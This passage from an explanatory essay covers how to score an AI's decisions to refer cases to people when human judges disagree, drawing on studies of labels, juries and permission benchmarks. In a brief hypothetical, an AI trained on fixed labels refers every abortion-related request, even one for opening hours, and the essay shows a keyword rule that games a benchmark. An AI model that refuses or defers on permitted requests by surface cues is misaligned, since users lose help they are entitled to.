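The break-even ratio is an estimate. Policy B's 300 extra referrals include 18 that were needed, or 6%. If the 1,000 cases are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.6% to 9.3%, which puts the break-even ratio between about 10 and 27. The doctor's ratio of 20 is within this range, so testing more cases could change which policy the doctor prefers, and therefore which policy has a majority. More testing would settle the matter only if all three stakeholders accepted the same reference labels.

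## How can referrals be scored when people disagree about which ones were needed?

Suppose a panel of managers finds that 50 of the 1,000 cases needed a person, as before, but a panel of customers finds 120. The table compares Policies A and B using each panel's labels.

| | Managers' labels | Customers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that needed a person | 50 | 120 |
| Policy A: missed, unneeded | 20, 70 | 75, 55 |
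| Policy B: missed, unneeded | 2, 352 | 10, 290 |
| B does less harm than A if R is above | 15.7 | 3.6 |

At R = 10, Policy A does less harm by the managers' labels and Policy B does less by the customers'. Before choosing between the panels, the evaluator should find out why they disagree. The customers may expect more errors from the AI or mind errors more. They may also think a person should make some decisions even if the AI would get them right.

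### Likely errors and unsettled questions

An AI has a reason to refer a case if its answer is likely to be wrong, and it may also have one if people disagree about the right answer. Suppose a survey finds that the users of a neighborhood website are split 55 to 45 on whether crime reports should name suspects. An AI that has seen the survey is almost certain to be "right" when scored against the majority view. Scores based on the AI's errors, such as selective risk, would therefore count a referral here as unneeded, although nearly half the users would object to the AI's decision.

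*CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows that training for one of these reasons can give different results from training for both. The system is used on microscopy sequences, rather than questions of values, to classify whether a thin neck still connects two tiny fluid-filled sacs called vesicles. Most of the tests used simulated vesicles, so the researchers knew which sequences were too unclear to support an answer. They trained one version to abstain on likely errors and another to abstain on unclear sequences as well. Each version abstained on 200 of every 1,000 sequences, and the table converts the paper's percentages to counts per 1,000.

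| Trained to abstain on | Errors in the 800 answers | Unclear sequences among the 200 declined |
|---|---|---|
| Likely errors | 32 | 83 |
| Likely errors and unclear sequences | 37 | 127 |

The version trained on errors alone scores better on selective risk, although the version with extra training declined about 50% more of the unclear sequences. The extra training helped only when the system compared how well two explanations, "connected" and "separate", fitted the sequence. It changed almost nothing when the system used standard features.

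The evidence for value questions is indirect. A better view would settle whether two vesicles are connected, but not whether a website should name suspects. People also have to label which moral questions are open, because a simulator can't.

### Labels that already contain a cost ratio

Two judges can agree that a case has a 5% chance of causing harm and still label it differently, only because they disagree about R, the ratio of the harm from a missed referral to the harm from an unneeded one. A judge with an R of 50 has a referral threshold of 2% and says the case needed a person, while a judge with an R of 5 has a threshold of 17% and says it didn't.

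An evaluator who uses the cautious judge's labels and also weights each missed referral by 50 counts the judge's caution twice. Suppose 1,000 cases look alike to the AI, but 100 of them each have a 5% chance of causing harm and the rest have none.

| How the evaluator counts misses | AI acts on all 1,000 | AI refers all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harms, weighted by 50 | 250 | 995 |
| The judge's labels, weighted by 50 | 5,000 | 900 |

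If the AI acts on everything, it would cause 5 harms on average, which count as 250 units. Referring everything would count as 995 units, so acting is better even at R = 50. But the judge labels all 100 risky cases as needing a person, so the second row counts 100 misses instead of 5 and makes referring everything look better. An AI trained on this score would refer these cases at an average risk as low as 0.1%, as if R were about 1,000. If labels already reflect the judges' own ratios, the evaluator should weight both kinds of mistake equally.

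Judges' labels also differ because some judges assess risk better than others. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* describes a study of 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments at US veterans' hospitals. The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia most often also missed the most cases, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. If the radiologists had differed only in how they weighed misses against false alarms, those who diagnosed it most often should have missed the fewest.

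When the correct diagnosis is known, researchers can measure skill and caution separately. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* did so for six examiners looking for cancer in a salivary gland. The two examiners worst at telling malignant tumors from benign ones were also the most willing to call a tumor malignant. This method doesn't work for value questions because they have no confirmed answer.

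### Asking about the parts

An evaluator can keep R out of the labels by asking each judge what could have gone wrong, how likely that was and how bad it would have been. Both judges in the 5% case would then give the same probability, and the evaluator could see that they disagree only about the harm.

People sometimes agree on the parts of a question even when they disagree on the whole. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators considered 100 moral dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on what would be best for the person described (Fleiss' kappa of 0.92), but much less on which action was preferable (0.32 to 0.36).

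Combining the parts into one judgment is harder. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, asked some people whether an item had certain features, such as whether a meal was high in sugar. They asked others whether the item broke a rule that banned those features. Each group had 20 people per item. For 3.5% of online comments and 37.8% of school meals, applying the rule to the first group's answers gave significantly different results from asking about violations directly. On average, applying the rule this way led to more violations than asking directly in all four kinds of material tested.

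An evaluator who calculates the need for a referral from separate answers may therefore label more cases as needing one than people would if asked directly. The study used yes-or-no features instead of probabilities, so it isn't a direct test of this. It would still be sensible to ask judges for an overall verdict too, and to investigate any cases where it differs from the calculated one. Judges should also say whether they would want a person to decide even if the AI would make the same decision. Otherwise, the questions cover only the risk of harm and leave out unsettledness.

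### Scoring without one true label

Majority vote is the most common way to combine labels, but evaluators often leave out the most divisive cases. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a study of ethical judgments, treats the majority label as a "pragmatic comparison point" and excludes items without a usable majority. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, excludes scenarios with an ambiguous context or several defensible labels. Excluding these cases makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it may remove some of the cases that most needed referral to a human.

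The majority vote of a small panel is also an unreliable guide to what most people think. If 60% of a population would want a referral, a panel of three randomly chosen people will still vote against it 35% of the time.

Scoring the AI against each judge separately shows how much its score depends on the judge. In Pochampally's test of when agents should ask permission, where students were the judges, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one student on 52.7% of scenarios and with another on 77.9%. The ranking of the ten models was much more stable, with a correlation of at least 0.83 between the rankings based on any two students' answers. The test is therefore better evidence of which models agree more with the students than of how often any model is right.

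A probability label records how the judges split. If two of three judges say a case needed a person, its label is 67%, and the evaluator can use a Brier score to compare the AI's stated probability with that label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, has abandoned single labels and scores systems on how well they predict both vote shares and individual annotators' answers.

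Pochampally also scored models on how closely the frequency of each response over five trials matched its vote share. Qwen 3.6 27B ranked seventh by majority label but third by this score, probably in part because its answers varied more from trial to trial. Predicting a split vote is useful, but an agent doesn't reach a compromise by deleting a file in a third of its runs when one judge in three would allow it.

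Some methods give more weight to annotators who seem reliable. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) did this to produce probability labels for moral content in over 100,000 texts. Weighting reduces the influence of careless annotators, but it can treat someone who consistently dissents on principle as unreliable.

Averaging the managers' and customers' labels in the example gives a break-even ratio of 6.2, which is correct for neither panel. Reporting both panels' ratios, 3.6 and 15.7, is more informative. Anyone with an R below 3.6 or above 15.7 can then choose a policy without deciding which panel is right.

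### How majority labels treat minority views

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports a study of about 20,000 social-media posts. Three crowd-workers had labeled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the posts used for training. The researchers trained a small language model in three ways and compared its predictions with the workers' labels.

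| Trained on | Matches the label on agreed posts | Matches the majority on disputed posts | Matches a dissenter on disputed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 29% |
| Vote shares | 80% | 58% | 31% |
| Each worker's own labels | 83% | 55% | 31% |

Training on richer labels barely changed how often the model agreed with dissenters. In the third version, the researchers averaged the predictions for all the workers, which may have hidden minority views that the model had learned. They conclude that the problem is how people collect labels, and recommend replacing the three categories with a graded scale.

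But their main measure of success is agreement with the majority, so a model that represented dissenters better would do worse on it. When workers split two to one, no single verdict can match more than two of them. The dataset also doesn't record who the workers were, so a dissenter may not belong to a minority group.

Even tests designed to handle disagreement can favor the majority. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether an AI could replace a human annotator by measuring its agreement with a panel. In simulations with ten annotators in two groups, an AI that followed the larger group could pass even when it was somewhat less consistent than the humans.

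### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose views count. Its model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate the toxicity of a comment. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, and the system repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their ratings and combines them.

Eighteen moderators of online communities used the system to design juries. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset would have supplied by default, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one verdict for everyone.

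Later results are mixed. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) tested jury learning on five datasets, where it was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the largest, which also consists of toxicity ratings. *Who and What?* (2026) found that individual differences may explain much of the variation in labels, so a jury chosen by age, gender or race may not represent the views its designer had in mind. Gordon and colleagues reduce this problem by modeling individuals instead of groups.

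For referrals, a simulated jury could predict which cases will divide people and who is likely to object. But simulating a jury doesn't involve asking real people, so it can't replace the referral itself. The developer also has to choose the jurors, which raises the same questions of fairness as choosing whose weighting of missed against unneeded referrals to use.

### Disagreement as a signal to refer

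An organization could have its AI refer any case likely to divide people, but the AI's own confidence may not help it recognize those cases. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 moral dilemmas from an online forum, with about 52,000 judgments from its users. They asked language models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. When people were split almost evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by an average of 34 percentage points. The models often gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time they judged one of these dilemmas.

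Other studies differ on how well model uncertainty tracks disagreement among people. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found that image classifiers could be confident and unanimous about images that divided people. But in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models disagreed with one another much more on texts that had divided human coders. Most of the models were also more sensitive to small prompt changes on those texts.

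These findings are compatible if each model is confident but the models disagree with each other. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) describes this pattern in a task where models had to decide what an automated checker could verify. On contested cases, the models gave confident, opposite answers, and the same model could reverse itself when the researchers rephrased the question. Comparing answers across several models and wordings therefore probably gives a better signal than one model's confidence.

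Another option is to train a model to predict disagreement directly. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* describes a 2019 study in which Raghu and colleagues did this to decide which medical cases should get a second opinion. Direct prediction worked better than using a classifier's confidence. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), by contrast, models trained on vote shares to detect sexism were only slightly better than a simple word-based method at identifying the comments that divided annotators.

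Disagreement can also come from careless labeling. Muhumuza and colleagues checked for this by comparing the words workers had highlighted to justify their labels. On posts disputed between "hateful" and "offensive", 58% of the pairs of workers who chose different labels shared at least half of their highlighted words. Most of these pairs had apparently drawn different conclusions from the same words. An evaluator can also show judges some cases twice, since disagreement from people who contradict themselves is weak evidence that a question is open. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) proposes letting annotators answer "can't solve" instead of guessing when a case is ambiguous.

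People may also disagree about a factual question that the evidence has settled, such as whether vaccines cause autism. The AI shouldn't treat the answer as a matter of opinion just because a panel splits on it.

Judges can also all agree and still overlook a problem. Suppose an agent is about to publish a group photo from an office party, and every judge approves because none of them considered that someone in it might be hiding from a violent former partner. If 5% of people would object to an action, a random panel of three has an 86% chance of including none of them. The panel would need 59 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even a panel of thousands won't help if it excludes the people who would object.

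### What a fixed score would teach

An AI trained on a fixed set of labels may learn to recognize controversial cases by their surface features rather than by what makes them controversial. It could then refer every request that mentions abortion, even one for a clinic's opening hours. It could also decide alone whether to keep running a dead user's social-media account, because no annotator labeled such a case.

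Pochampally showed that a system can score well with little understanding. After seeing the benchmark, he wrote a three-line rule that looks for 15 phrases suggesting missing information and 14 words suggesting risk. It agreed with the students' majority label on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten language models achieved. But the rule's decision changed in only nine of the benchmark's 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one important respect, such as whether a deletion is permanent.

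A high score for judging proposed actions also doesn't guarantee that an agent will ask when it acts. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the students most often, chose to ask permission in 47.5% of cases when judging proposed actions, but asked the user in only 4.2% when carrying out the same tasks with tools. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

To make it harder for an AI to score well by relying on surface patterns, evaluators can include matched pairs, replace the cases regularly and score agents while they work. They should also keep some topics out of training, then check whether the AI refers open questions about those topics. Different judges should label the new cases, because the original panel would probably miss the same things again.

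### Asking the people affected

An organization can also review cases afterward with the people they affected. This can reveal harms that no annotator imagined, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which questions will be controversial.

Reviewers should ask what happened and how bad it was before asking whether the AI should have made a referral. In the earlier example with 100 risky cases, about five people would report harm. Weighting those five reports by 50 gives the correct total of 250 units, without counting anyone's caution twice. If reviewers asked only whether a referral was needed, people who were harmed would probably say yes and the others would probably say no, however risky the case had looked at the time.

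Some people will object to the AI deciding at all, even if they like the result. Reviewers should record this objection separately because it is evidence that the question was unsettled, not that the AI made an error.

Later review misses people who never learn what the AI did or can't respond. The radiology study counted a pneumonia case as missed only if the patient returned to the emergency room within 10 days and tested positive. That rule leaves out patients who recovered at home, died or sought care elsewhere. Complaints would be even less complete, because they seldom reveal that a referral was unneeded. An organization should therefore contact people from a random sample of both handled and referred cases, including people other than the user who gave the instruction.

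Reviewing cases also burdens the people affected. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend having members of targeted communities label hateful posts, but warn that this exposes them to more abuse. They call for fair pay, voluntary participation, content warnings and mental-health support. When an action is irreversible, reviewing it afterwards can improve later decisions but comes too late for the person harmed, so it can't replace a referral beforehand.
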